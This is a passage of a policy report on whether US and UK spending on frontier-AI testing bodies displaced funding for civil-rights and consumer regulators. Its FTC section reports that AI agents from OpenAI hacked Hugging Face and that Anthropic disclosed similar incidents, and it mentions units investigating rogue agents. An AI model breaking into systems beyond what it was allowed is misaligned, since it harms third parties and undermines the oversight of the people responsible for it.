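| Fundamental and applied metrology (the science of measurement) | $52.9m | 21% |
| Quantum science | $29.5m | 32% |
| Biotechnology | $20.4m | 35% |
| Six smaller lines together | $42.3m | 13% |

These cuts total $145.1 million, nine times CAISI's increase. If the White House had given that increase to the other nine lines instead, they would still have lost about $129 million. NIST cited cost savings and mission priorities as reasons for the quantum and biotechnology cuts. It didn't propose to abolish any positions in the nine lines, so the cuts would fall on grants, contracts and equipment.

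Measurement science, quantum research and biotechnology belong to neither AI agenda. Of the nine lines, cybersecurity and privacy is the closest to present harms. It would lose $4.5 million, or 5%, the smallest proportional cut of the nine. Even if all of that money came from privacy work and went to CAISI, it would pay for little more than a quarter of the increase.

The White House proposed increases for both CAISI and the EEOC, while treating most of NIST less generously. It requested $455 million for the EEOC, about $20 million more than in 2026 and roughly what the commission received in 2025. More money for the EEOC doesn't guarantee more cases about hiring software, because its leaders choose which kinds of discrimination to pursue.

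### The House cut to the EEOC

House Republicans rejected the EEOC increase. Bloomberg Law's *House Republicans Propose $55 Million Funding Cut for EEOC* (2026) reported on 29 April that their bill would cut the commission's funding by 12.8%, to $379.5 million, when its staffing was already at a historic low. The committee approved the bill 32 to 28 on 13 May.

The table shows where the House bill moved money. The figures come from the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies*.

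| Body | House bill for 2027 | Change from 2026 | Difference from the president's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEOC | $380m | −$55m | −$75m |
| NIST laboratories | $725m | −$119m | −$4m |
| Export-control bureau | $450m | +$215m | none |
| FBI | $11.4bn | +$746m | −$1.1bn |
| Legal Services Corporation | $268m | −$272m | +$247m |
| National Science Foundation | $7.0bn | −$1.8bn | +$3.0bn |
| NASA | $24.4bn | none | +$5.6bn |

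If the House gave CAISI its whole requested increase of $16.1 million and took every dollar of it from the EEOC, that would account for about 29% of the EEOC's $55.8 million loss, or 30% if the increase is $17 million, the June figure. At least $38 million of the cut would still have another cause. If only the $11 million for rapid testing counts as frontier-risk work, the share falls to about a fifth.

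That is a very generous upper limit. The EEOC's 2026 budget is about 0.6% of the bill's $70.1 billion non-defense allocation. If every civilian agency in the bill had instead paid for CAISI's increase in proportion to its budget, the EEOC would have contributed about $100,000, less than 0.2% of what it stood to lose.

CAISI may not have received the increase. The House gave NIST's laboratories slightly less than the president had requested, and neither party's summary of the bill gives an amount for CAISI.

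The EEOC cut can't be counted as a $55 million loss to the present-harm agenda either, because most of the commission's work concerns discrimination by human managers and only some involves software. But a smaller commission has fewer investigators for every kind of case, including complaints about hiring algorithms.

The Bureau of Industry and Security is more likely than CAISI to have displaced EEOC funding. It enforces export controls, including those on advanced AI chips, and its $215 million increase is almost four times the EEOC's loss. If chip controls count as frontier-risk policy, that agenda arguably gained far more from this bill than CAISI's budget suggests. But the bureau controls exports of many other technologies, and House Republicans justified its increase by citing competition with China and the president's export strategy. The president had also requested the same $450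 million for the bureau along with $455 million for the EEOC, so funding one did not rule out funding the other.

The House could also have found money for the EEOC elsewhere. It gave NASA $5.6 billion more than the president requested, and 1.3% of that extra money would have closed the gap between the EEOC's funding and the president's request. The FBI's increase was more than 13 times the EEOC cut, although some of the FBI's budget counts as defense and comes from a separate part of the allocation.

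The cuts to similar bodies also suggest that AI testing was not the reason for the EEOC cut. The House bill cut the US Commission on Civil Rights by about 14%, close to the EEOC's 13%. It halved funding for the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid for people on low incomes, and abolished the Community Relations Service, a Justice Department office that mediates local conflicts. Including the EEOC's, the cuts totalled about $350 million, more than 20 times CAISI's requested increase. Republicans described the bill as reducing bureaucracy and ending diversity programmes, so they would probably have wanted similar cuts even if NIST did no AI testing.

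### Looking for a stated trade

The House Appropriations Committee adopted seven amendments, which it describes as covering technical changes, gun rights, the placement of prisoners, small businesses, crime and trafficking victims, and purchases of data from brokers. It describes none as moving money from the EEOC to AI testing. The data-broker amendment, which passed 32 to 25, restricts such purchases, so the bill that cut the EEOC's funding also strengthened privacy protections.

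Democrats had good reason to publicise such a trade if they knew of one. They accused Republicans of gutting science, legal aid and programmes to prevent violence, but they listed the EEOC cut without connecting it to AI.

The Senate Appropriations Committee came closer to describing its bill as a trade-off. Its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* refers to a balance between "competing priorities" and to "limited resources". The priorities it names are law enforcement, national security, economic development, scientific research and space exploration. The list omits civil rights and AI safety, though the statement later includes AI among the fields of research that the senators wanted to support.

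Lobbyists for AI testing did not ask for money to be taken from the EEOC either. In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an AI policy group, and 25 other organisations wrote to House appropriators asking for more money for NIST and CAISI. The signatories included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns on catastrophic risk, Public Knowledge, a consumer-rights group, and Workday, which sells hiring software. The American Civil Liberties Union, the Center for Democracy & Technology and AI Now, the three organisations named earlier from the 2024 coalition, did not sign.

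The letter suggests that groups from both camps see NIST as useful to them, partly because its risk framework covers many kinds of harm. It doesn't mention the EEOC, but it asked the four most senior House members responsible for this bill to prioritise NIST. Because the allocation was fixed, any extra money had to come from another agency, and the letter left Congress to choose which one.

### The Senate bill and the missing final budget

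Senate appropriators published their version, which totals $81.1 billion, on 12 November 2026. House Republicans reported an allocation of $77.3 billion for the House bill, while Democrats put the bill at $80 billion. Even the smaller gap between the Senate and House totals, about $1.1 billion, is 19 times the proposed EEOC cut. The spending limit a House subcommittee works under in May can therefore rise before the bill becomes law, if the two chambers agree on a higher total.

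*Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, a bill summary from Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans, lists $414.2 million for the export-control bureau, less than in the House bill, and $11.5 billion for the FBI, slightly more than in the House bill. It also lists $8.8 billion for the National Science Foundation, which would reverse the House cut, and $1.1 billion for NIST. It has no separate line for the EEOC or CAISI, so it doesn't show whether senators accepted the House cut to the EEOC or the increase requested for CAISI.

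By early December 2026 Congress had not settled the 2027 budget. The government was running on a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps funding at roughly the previous year's levels. President Trump signed it on 2 September, according to Mondaq's *Washington’s New Deadline*, and it was due to expire on 11 December. The law firm Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026) reported that by late November the House had passed only three of the twelve regular spending bills and the Senate had passed none. Democrats had won control of Congress from January, and Patty Murray, their senior member on the Senate Appropriations Committee, wanted another short stopgap so that the new majority could shape the final bills.

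The law firm Steptoe reported in *The Topline* (2026) that Republicans and Democrats were hundreds of billions of dollars apart on the totals for defense and non-defense spending, much more than anything at stake between CAISI and the EEOC. The outcome of that dispute will determine how much the Commerce, Justice, Science subcommittees have to divide.

The White House budget office was preparing for a stopgap lasting until 31 March 2027. Its latest list of requested exceptions, which would let some programmes spend more than in 2026, included NASA's Moon programme, submarines and missile defense, according to Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026). Congress could also fund the rest of the fiscal year through a continuing resolution. Mondaq's *FY2027 Federal Funding* explains that a full-year resolution would largely keep 2026 funding priorities and block increases unless Congress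 made specific exceptions. Without exceptions, the EEOC would stay at about $435 million and CAISI at about $11 million.

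## Why US consumer and civil-rights agencies have lost capacity since 2025

The EEOC and two consumer-protection agencies, the FTC and the CFPB, have shrunk since President Trump returned to office in January 2025. The EEOC had already lost a sixth of its staff when House Republicans proposed cutting its 2027 budget.

| Agency | Earlier staff | Latest staff | Earlier budget | Latest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
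| EEOC | 2,170 employees (October 2024) | 1,809 employees (October 2025) | $455m (2025) | $435m (2026) |
| FTC | 1,292 FTEs (2024) | 1,225 FTEs (2025) | $425.7m (2025) | $383.6m (2026) |
| CFPB | about 1,689 employees (spring 2025) | 1,174 employees (March 2026) | $755.1m (2024) | $568.6m (2026, expected) |

The EEOC and CFPB figures count people employed at one moment, while the FTC figures measure work done over a whole fiscal year. Fiscal 2025 began in October 2024, so the FTC's figure for that year includes more than three months under President Biden and probably understates how far its staff had fallen by the end of the year. No figure in the table counts AI staff separately.

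### Fewer people at the EEOC

The EEOC can investigate an employer that screens applicants with software, negotiate a settlement and, if that fails, sue. In 2023 iTutorGroup, a tutoring company, agreed to pay $365,000 to settle an EEOC case over application software that automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over.

The staff figures come from the EEOC's *FY 2027 Agency Performance Plan and FY 2025 Agency Performance Report*. The loss of 361 employees fell most heavily on the Office of Field Programs, which runs the local offices that investigate complaints against private employers, and the Office of Federal Sector, which handles complaints from federal employees.

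The commission's appropriation was still $455 million in the year these people left, so a smaller budget did not force them out. The EEOC gives no cause in its account of the loss. The most likely cause is government-wide policy. Trump froze most federal hiring on his first day in office, which restricted the EEOC's hiring that year, and within days the administration was offering federal employees paid leave if they agreed to resign. The EEOC has since begun to fill some key vacancies, and it expected to end fiscal 2026 with about as many employees as it had at the start.

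Andrea Lucas, the commission's chair, argues that it is doing more with fewer people. It resolved 90,743 discrimination charges in fiscal 2025, 4% more than the year before, and won a record $528 million for workers outside the federal government before going to court. But people filed 88,201 new charges, almost as many as in 2024. If filings continue at that rate, the load will rise from about 41 to about 49 new charges per employee. The totals also don't show how many charges concerned software. Those cases are hard to investigate quickly because they require data on every applicant and someone who can analyse it.

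AI appears in the EEOC's plan. The agency's inspector general listed AI among three main management challenges, and the EEOC responded by describing its own use of AI for court transcripts, drafting and legal research.

### The FTC asked for its own cut

The FTC can act against any business practice that is unfair or deceptive, which makes it the closest thing the US has to a general AI regulator. In December 2023 it banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance. Rite Aid's system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, more often in stores in Black and Asian neighbourhoods.

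FTC records show that the agency's workforce reached 1,292 full-time equivalents in 2024, more than in any of the previous five years. As at the EEOC, staffing then fell before funding did. The FTC's workforce shrank by 5% in 2025 while its appropriation stayed at $425.7 million.

In its *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Justification*, the FTC then proposed cutting consumer protection from 583 FTEs to 551 and from $213.2 million to $194.6 million. Competition work, mainly antitrust, would lose more staff, falling from 600 FTEs to 549. Congress later granted exactly the $383.6 million requested for the two programs. *FTC Submits Budget Request for FY 2027*, by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, puts the approved workforce at 1,100 FTEs, also matching the request.

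The FTC changed course for 2027. Its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* requests $426.7 million and 1,183 FTEs, including 583 for consumer protection. That would restore the 32 posts, although the document's summary table shows no change because its 2026 column uses the higher 2025 funding level. Congress has not yet settled the 2027 budget, so the posts have not been restored.

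FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told MLex (2026) that he needed the money requested from Congress for expensive lawsuits and for antitrust economists, lawyers and paralegals. The request's consumer protection section lists robocalls, children's privacy, speech on large platforms and the Take It Down Act, which requires websites to remove intimate images posted without consent, including deepfakes. That section doesn't mention frontier AI. If Congress grants the money, the request proposes more work on one present AI harm, deepfakes, but none specifically on catastrophic risk.

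### The CFPB's plan for 556 employees

The CFPB writes and enforces rules for lenders and examines their records. In 2022 it warned lenders that they must give rejected applicants specific reasons, even if the decision came from an algorithm too complex for the lender to explain.

The administration first tried to close most of the bureau. Its 2025 plan would have dismissed 1,482 of about 1,689 employees, or 88%, according to Kornfeld and Gehn, in *The GAO Report on the CFPB Reorganization*, a summary of findings by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. A federal court blocked the dismissals. Deputy Director Geoffrey Gradler then proposed a smaller cut, which the Justice Department filed in court at the end of March. Gradler (2026), in *CFPB Workforce Restructuring Plan*, set out these numbers:

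| Division | Authorised posts, 2025 | People on board, 2026 | Posts to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision | 523 | 350 | 77 |
| Operations | 341 | 255 | 133 |
| Enforcement | 254 | 137 | 50 |
| Research, monitoring and regulations | 228 | 142 | 125 |
| Consumer response and education | 152 | 127 | 90 |
| All others | 210 | 163 | 81 |
| Total as stated in the plan | 1,723 | 1,174 | 556 |

(The divisions' authorised posts add up to 1,708, and the plan doesn't explain the missing 15.)

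The Enforcement division has already lost nearly half its staff, although no one has yet been laid off under this plan. The plan would leave it with a fifth of the posts authorised in 2025. Supervision, whose examiners can ask a lender how its credit model works, would keep 15%. The Office of Fair Lending, which coordinates work on credit discrimination, would go from 15 authorised posts to four. The bureau has scheduled 64 examinations for 2026, compared with 107 in 2024. Most of the cut in examinations falls on non-bank lenders, which include many of the online firms that approve loans automatically.

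Gradler gave three main reasons: Trump's January 2025 executive order on deregulation, the judgement of the bureau's leaders that it should do less, and a lower cap on its funding. In July 2025 Congress cut the maximum the CFPB can draw from the Federal Reserve each year from 12% to 6.5% of the Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for later growth in labour costs. The cap for 2026 is $466.8 million, compared with the roughly $862 million the old formula would have allowed.

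Gradler called it "mathematically impossible" to obey the cap without reducing the workforce, because pay alone accounted for $526.4 million of the 2025 budget. But that budget assumed 1,723 posts. At the same average cost, the 1,174 people still employed would cost about $359 million, leaving $108 million under the cap for everything else. Everything else cost $280 million in the 2025 budget, so the bureau still had to cut contracts and offices heavily. Its active contracts fell from 533 in fiscal 2024 to 252 by March 2026.

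The bureau's chief financial officer has since undercut Gradler's argument by telling the court that the bureau could pay its current staff indefinitely under the cap, as long as costs grow no faster than a standard index of wages and benefits (National Law Review, *Court Pauses Litigation Over CFPB Workforce Reduction Plan*, 2026). The cap may therefore explain why the CFPB can't return to its old size, but it doesn't require the bureau to cut another 618 people.

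The workload argument for cutting staff is weaker still, because the new leaders had created most of the spare capacity that Gradler proposed to remove. He wrote that Enforcement needed fewer people because few cases remained. By his own count, those leaders had dismissed or withdrawn from 19 public enforcement actions and had ended, softened or promised not to act on 22 orders. Seven other actions had been resolved and eight were pending.

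The courts have kept the dismissals on hold. In June 2026 a federal appeals court sent the revised plan back to the district judge but refused to let the cuts begin (Cai, 2026, *Federal court blocks Trump from enacting new plans to slash consumer watchdog*). On 10 July the judge paused the case at the request of the bureau and its employees' union, so that Brian Johnson, Trump's nominee for director, could review the plan if the Senate confirmed him. The injunction stays in force during the pause. If the CFPB has no confirmed director by 3 January 2027, the parties must tell the judge the next day whether they want the pause to continue. Employees can still leave, and the bureau has found other ways to encourage them to, such as announcing in May that everyone would have to work from Washington.

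### Giving up disparate impact

An agency can stop bringing a certain kind of case without losing any lawyers. Since 2025, the EEOC and the CFPB have largely stopped using disparate impact, the main legal basis for many cases of discrimination by software.

Suppose hiring software screens 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and passes 400 of the men and 250 of the women. The women's pass rate is 62.5% of the men's. Since the 1970s, US regulators have used a rule of thumb that treats anything below 80% as a warning sign. In a disparate-impact case, the employer would have to show that the screening was necessary for the job. If an agency will pursue only intentional discrimination, its investigators have to show that somebody meant to exclude women. They have no case if the software learned the pattern from old hiring records without anyone choosing it.

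In an April 2025 executive order, Trump told federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. That September, the Associated Press reported that the EEOC had told staff in a memo to close the remaining disparate-impact charges by the end of the month. The commission had already taken down its 2023 guidance on how disparate-impact law applies to hiring software.

The EEOC performance plan prioritises cases about discrimination linked to diversity programmes, preference for foreign workers, women's "sex-based rights" and religious liberty. Lucas describes the change as a return to evenhanded enforcement and criticises the pursuit of "equity" in outcomes. The commission could still bring the iTutorGroup case, because someone had written an age limit into the software. It would have much more trouble challenging a system that reached a similar result by penalising long careers.

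At the CFPB, Gradler wrote that the bureau would pursue only intentional discrimination with identified victims and would bring no cases based "solely on statistical evidence". In November 2025 the bureau also proposed a rule under which the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main federal law against discrimination in lending, would not cover disparate impact. The rule matters beyond the bureau's caseload because lenders and other regulators look to it when they interpret the act. A later director could change the bureau's priorities with a memo, but undoing a final rule would require another round of rulemaking.

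The EEOC's retreat leaves the law on disparate impact in place. Congress wrote disparate impact into the employment statute in 1991, and an executive order can't repeal it. Workers can still sue employers themselves, but an applicant rejected by software seldom has the data to show how it treated other applicants. An agency with investigative powers could have demanded that data.

The staffing table doesn't show these losses, and more money would not reverse them. If Congress granted the increase the White House requested, Lucas could hire investigators and assign all of them to other kinds of discrimination.

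### The reasons officials gave

The stated reasons for these losses do not include frontier AI risk. Officials cited deregulation, the funding cap and efficiency for those at the CFPB. Ferguson told House appropriators in 2025 that the FTC had cut its workforce while meeting Trump's goal of "reducing the size of the federal government". The objection to disparate impact was ideological and covered areas from school discipline to mortgages.

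In one case the stated reason did involve AI. In December 2025 the FTC set aside an order it had made a year earlier against Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce detailed fake customer reviews. The commission said the order placed an undue burden on AI innovation. The present-harm agenda lost this order because of enthusiasm for AI, not concern about catastrophic risk.

Officials may leave out their real reasons, but the timing also shows that the CFPB did not lose out to a growing AI testing programme. The bureau told most of its staff to stop work in February 2025, when funding for the institute that became CAISI was flat. The two also have separate sources of money. Many Republicans had wanted to weaken or abolish the bureau since its creation, long before government officials worried about losing control of an AI system.

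### The FTC's inquiry into AI labs

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. This is the best candidate for direct competition between the AI harm and frontier-risk agendas, because one agency with a fixed staff handles both.

The FTC opened the inquiry in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic later disclosed incidents of its own. But the FTC had already taken early steps in the inquiry before OpenAI disclosed the hack, according to a person with knowledge of the inquiry cited in a New York Times article, which The Indian Express ran as *US FTC investigates OpenAI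 and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*.

On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. The subpoenas cover records of security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and from people at other AI companies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The inquiry also includes METR, an independent research group that OpenAI and Anthropic had used to analyse incidents (Infobae, 2026, *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad*). By early November the FTC had not accused anyone of breaking the law.

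The inquiry combines frontier-risk work with ordinary consumer protection, so the same investigator could work for both agendas. Agents that break into other companies' systems are an early form of the loss of control that the frontier-risk agenda addresses. But the law involved is the one the FTC uses against scams, and checking whether a company's privacy policy is true is routine consumer-protection work. Ferguson also rejects the idea that AI systems act on their own. He said in September that logs from the incidents showed the systems following instructions, and he wants companies to be responsible for their products as a toolmaker would be.

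The FTC has not said publicly which division runs the inquiry or how many staff work on it. The inquiry's legal basis suggests that it belongs to the Bureau of Consumer Protection, which handles unfair and deceptive practices. If 20 people worked on it full time, they would make up 3.6% of the 551 full-time equivalents (FTEs) that the commission requested for consumer protection in 2026. The inquiry would have to occupy 32 people full time to match the cut that the FTC requested in 2025, before the inquiry existed.

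The commission would have to find those 20 people. It asked Congress for 83 more full-time-equivalent staff than it had for 2026, so its leaders evidently don't think they have people to spare. Two of the four conditions for displacement, a shared pool and a binding ceiling, are probably present. The other two, a matching loss and evidence of a trade, are missing so far.

The FTC has even started new work on present harms. On 28 October, two weeks after the subpoenas, it ordered nine airline, ride-share, food-delivery and retail companies to explain how they use personal data to set prices and gig workers' pay. The National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study* says the orders also cover how companies decide which workers see which jobs. Automated decisions like these, about people who can't see how they are made, are close to the core of the present-harm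 agenda. At a Senate hearing in December, Chris Mufarrige, who heads the FTC's consumer-protection work, hinted that the commission was looking into Google's AI features in schools. He said it was taking the matter very seriously, according to Boursorama's *La FTC s'intéresse à l'IA de Google dans les établissements scolaires*.

Finishing the study will take more work than opening it did. The nine companies have 45 days to respond, so their answers are due from mid-December, when staff may also be reading thousands of pages from the AI labs. If the same people do both, one job will probably wait. Outsiders wouldn't see the delay, because the FTC rarely announces that an investigation has slowed. Staff time records would show it, and the commission's next budget justification might too, since the FTC breaks down its consumer-protection spending by activity each year. A fall in privacy or fraud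 work in fiscal 2027 that matched a rise in work on AI labs would be the first real sign of displacement at any of the three agencies.

### Political cover

The frontier-risk agenda could still hurt the present-harm agenda without taking any of its budget or staff. An administration that investigates AI labs for rogue agents looks tough on AI. It may then face less political backlash for closing discrimination charges against employers that use little-known software.

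Recent events in Washington fit this account. Curi described the FTC inquiry as one of several steps the administration had taken to show that it was being firm with AI companies. Ferguson co-chairs Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, which has told AI companies to report safety incidents immediately. In late September, AI executives signed a voluntary pledge at the White House that covers major risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, but the meeting produced no movement towards new regulation. Days earlier, Trump had written that the Justice Department and other law-enforcement bodies would "rein things in if we have to". At the time, the EEOC was declining to use one of the main laws it has against biased software.

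The administration has been open about what it did, which counts against this theory, because people who are proud of a policy don't need cover for it. Lucas opens her commission's performance report by celebrating its new priorities, and Trump's officials have openly called for the CFPB's abolition. The timing doesn't fit either, since nearly all of these decisions date from 2025 and the incidents that made rogue agents a national story began in mid-2026.

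Political cover might instead help explain why nobody reverses the decisions. To test this, researchers could study the administration's opponents. They could count the letters and hearing questions that members of Congress devoted to the EEOC's and CFPB's retreat from disparate impact before and after July 2026, and compare them with those about a civil-rights issue unrelated to AI, such as school discipline. If questions about biased software fell while those about the other issue held steady, attention to catastrophic risk probably diverted some of the pressure. Hearing transcripts could also show whether officials respond to questions about discrimination by talking about the investigation of the labs. The strongest evidence would be an internal message in which an official proposed announcing action on rogue agents to soften criticism of the cuts.

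From January 2027, the new Democratic majority in Congress will choose what its committees investigate. Democrats object to the cuts and have no reason to protect the administration. If their committees spend the spring questioning AI executives about escaped agents and never ask Lucas about the charges her staff closed, the argument that frontier risk provides cover for the cuts will look much stronger than it does now.

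## The UK AI Security Institute and the UK's sectoral regulators

The UK has no general AI regulator. Regulators apply existing laws to AI in their own fields, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests the most capable models. The regulators get most of their money from the organisations they regulate, which limits how much of the regulators' funding the institute could take.

### How the UK divides the work

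The Conservative government proposed this arrangement in a 2023 white paper. Ministers wanted regulators to tailor their measures to the risks in each part of the economy. The government confirmed the plan in February 2024 in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which runs the institute. Labour kept the arrangement after winning the general election of July 2024.

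A bank that uses AI to approve loans may have to answer to three regulators. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can examine whether the bank treats customers fairly, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) can examine how it uses their personal data, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) can examine whether it discriminates. The communications regulator, Ofcom, handles online safety and has investigated X over its chatbot Grok. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026) reports that at least 13 UK regulators have remits that cover AI.

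The sectoral regulators mostly act once an AI system is in use. The institute examines models earlier, but developers give it access voluntarily and it can't block a release. By July 2026 it had more than 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 models, according to DSIT (2026).

### The institute's £240 million

In April 2023 the government announced an initial £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models, which became the institute that November. In June 2025 it promised the institute £240 million as part of a £2 billion AI plan, as Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported. That sounds like a large increase, but it covers four years. DSIT (2025) published the yearly figures in October:

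| Financial year | Planned budget |
|---|---|
| 2025/26 | £66m |
| 2026/27 | £60m |
| 2027/28 | £60m |
| 2028/29 | £60m |
| 2029/30 | £60m |
| Total from 2026/27 | £240m |

The new yearly figure was £6 million, or 9%, below the 2025/26 budget. The gap widened to £9 million when DSIT raised that year's budget to £69 million in its *Supplementary Estimate 2025-26*, a mid-year revision of its spending plans.

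In a footnote to the October table, DSIT says the money is meant "to maintain current operations", so it was not planning to shrink the institute despite the lower budget. It doesn't explain why the same operations would cost less, though 2025/26 may have included one-off costs. Inflation would also erode a flat budget. At 2% a year, £60 million in 2029/30 would buy what about £56.5 million bought in 2026/27. DSIT asked readers to treat all these figures as a guide, because it may move money between years and programmes.

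For most of 2026, the UK AI Security Institute had no planned funding increase that could have taken money from regulators.

That changed in October 2026, when the government promised the institute an additional £120 million but did not say over what period (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Spread evenly over the three years from 2027/28, the money would raise the yearly budget from £60 million to £100 million.

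The announcement followed a run of security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models. Two days earlier, governments and companies had taken websites offline after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by the technology trade body techUK, puts the whole AI security package at more than £415 million. The package includes a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats and a centre for finding weaknesses in the country's computer systems. The Budget also provided £40 million for a unit to investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

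The Treasury's list of AI spending includes nothing for regulators' work on AI. The present-harm agenda therefore missed out on funding, but it did not necessarily lose any to the frontier-risk agenda.

### Small grants for regulators' AI skills

The government has occasionally given regulators extra money for AI. In February 2024 it committed £10 million to help them develop skills, tools and research, according to PublicTechnology's *Ministers commit £10m to boost regulators’ AI expertise*. It admitted that some regulators were "less prepared" than others. It had not yet decided how to use the money, and officials would look for the best opportunities with regulators over the following weeks and months.

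In September 2025 the government announced £2.7 million to build regulators' capability and an £11 million fund for companies that develop ways of checking AI systems (MLex's *UK setting up AI assurance fund, investing in regulatory capability* (2025)).

It is unclear how much of the £10 million regulators spent, or on what. It is also unclear whether the £2.7 million was new money or part of the earlier commitment, so the two announcements total between £10 million and £12.7 million. A proper account would name each regulator that received a grant and the project it funded.

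The £2.7 million supplemented budgets that already paid for AI work, while the institute's £66 million for the same year was its entire budget. The 24 to 1 ratio between them therefore doesn't show how much the government favoured frontier risk, though critics could read it that way.

Ofcom's AI staffing shows how misleading the ratio is. Ofcom told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February that it had about 60 experts in AI and machine learning (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). If each costs £100,000 a year, an assumed round figure that includes pension and other costs, this one regulator spends £6 million a year on them, more than twice the £2.7 million. The institute has 100 or more technical staff, which is less than twice Ofcom's 60 if the total is close to 100.

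Comparing whole budgets would overstate how much the regulators spend on AI. The four regulators together receive more than £1 billion a year, about 16 times the institute's 2025/26 budget, but most of it pays for work unrelated to AI. A fair comparison would use each regulator's spending on AI, including the cost of lawyers and investigators who work on it part of the time.

### Which regulators could lose money to the institute

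| Regulator | Yearly money | AI specialists | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICO | about £100m in fees (2025/26) | unknown | Fees from organisations that handle personal data |
| Ofcom | about £190m in retained income (2025/26) | about 60 | Fees from communications companies and payments for radio spectrum |
| FCA | about £780m (2025/26) | unknown | Levies on financial firms |
| EHRC | £17.1m (2025/26) | unknown | Government grant |

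The FCA is the least likely of the four to lose funding to UK AISI. Banks, insurers and other financial firms fund it through levies, which ministers cannot redirect to the institute. Closing the institute would not change the FCA's budget.

The ICO is nearly as safe. Ministers set its data protection fee and could limit its income by refusing an increase, but the institute would gain nothing from that. Ofcom, however, keeps some spectrum payments that would otherwise go to the Treasury. In theory the Treasury could claim more of them and spend the money on anything, including AI testing.

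Ofcom and the ICO also receive small sums through DSIT. Parliament approves DSIT's spending on AI, broadband and both regulators under a single heading, so they formally share a pool, but little of the regulators' money comes from it. DSIT's capital budget included £2.9 million for the ICO in 2025/26, and only £0.5 million was planned for 2026/27. The institute's planned budget fell in the same year, so the ICO's cut doesn't correspond to an increase for the institute. Capital budgets also tend to drop when a building or computer project ends.

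Accounting rules make a trade-off between funding the institute and staffing regulators even less likely. DSIT classes the institute's budget as research and development, which counts as capital spending. The Treasury generally doesn't let departments use capital budgets for day-to-day costs such as investigators' salaries. If DSIT had never funded the institute, it could have spent the money on another research programme much more easily than on more staff at a regulator. The institute's £240 million is about 0.4% of DSIT's total research budget of £58.5 billion for 2026/27 to 2029/30.

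The regulators' grants for AI skills are more exposed to competition with the institute, because DSIT funds both. In the 2025/26 revision, it gave the institute an extra £3 million, slightly more than the £2.7 million it had announced for all regulators. An official could plausibly have chosen between the two. But DSIT also increased spending on several other research programmes in the same revision, and it doesn't link the institute's increase to the regulators' grants.

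#### The EHRC's frozen budget

The EHRC has the weakest finances of the four and the most direct responsibility for discrimination. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs it, told the committee that its budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, then the minimum it needed for its legal duties. She called this a 35% cut over the last ten years, evidently after inflation. The commission had also taken on new duties, such as those on gender pay gap reporting. It expected only a small cost-of-living increase for 2026/27.

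The EHRC depends on general taxation, so it competes with the institute when the Treasury divides money among departments. DSIT (2026) includes the ICO and Ofcom in its accountability system but not the EHRC, so no DSIT official could fund the institute by cutting the commission's grant. The Treasury would have to arrange such a transfer, or ministers from different departments would have to agree to it.

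The freeze began 11 years before the institute opened, under a government that was cutting spending across the public sector, so the institute can't have been its original cause. Ministers could have ended the freeze from 2023 and didn't, but they had already kept it through several elections when there was no frontier programme to pay for.

Restoring the lost value would not have cost much. If £17.1 million buys 35% less than it once did, making up the difference would take about £9 million a year. The £120 million promised to the institute in 2026 would cover that for about 13 years. Eight months before the Budget, Stephenson had told the committee that the government should first fund existing regulators sufficiently. techUK, by contrast, had used its Budget submission to ask for more money for the institute, and the Treasury provided it.

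This comparison makes a good case that the government should fund the EHRC better. It also suggests that the institute was not what prevented this. If the Treasury could find more than £415 million for AI security, it could probably have found another £9 million for the EHRC had ministers wanted to. A record showing that an EHRC bid was rejected because AI security took priority would change that assessment.

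Of the three regulators at the hearing, only the EHRC described lack of resources as a significant problem. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom said the pace of change was its biggest challenge, but one it was "resourced to meet". William Malcolm of the ICO said it could always do more with more resources, but worked "within the envelope we have" and chose the cases where it could have most effect.

### Dropping bias from the institute's remit

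The two agendas compete more directly inside the institute, where one leadership decides what researchers work on. The government launched the institute in November 2023 to examine risks ranging from bias and misinformation to loss of control. In February 2025 the government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute and announced that it would focus on the most serious risks, such as weapons development and cyberattacks, and not on bias or freedom of speech.

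This is close to an explicit choice between the agendas, because officials named one kind of work that the institute would leave aside and another that it would pursue, with the same staff and budget. It is unclear how much work on bias the institute lost. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that its work would not change. If he was right, the loss was small because few people had been working on bias. A count of researchers by subject before and after February 2025 would show the size of the loss.

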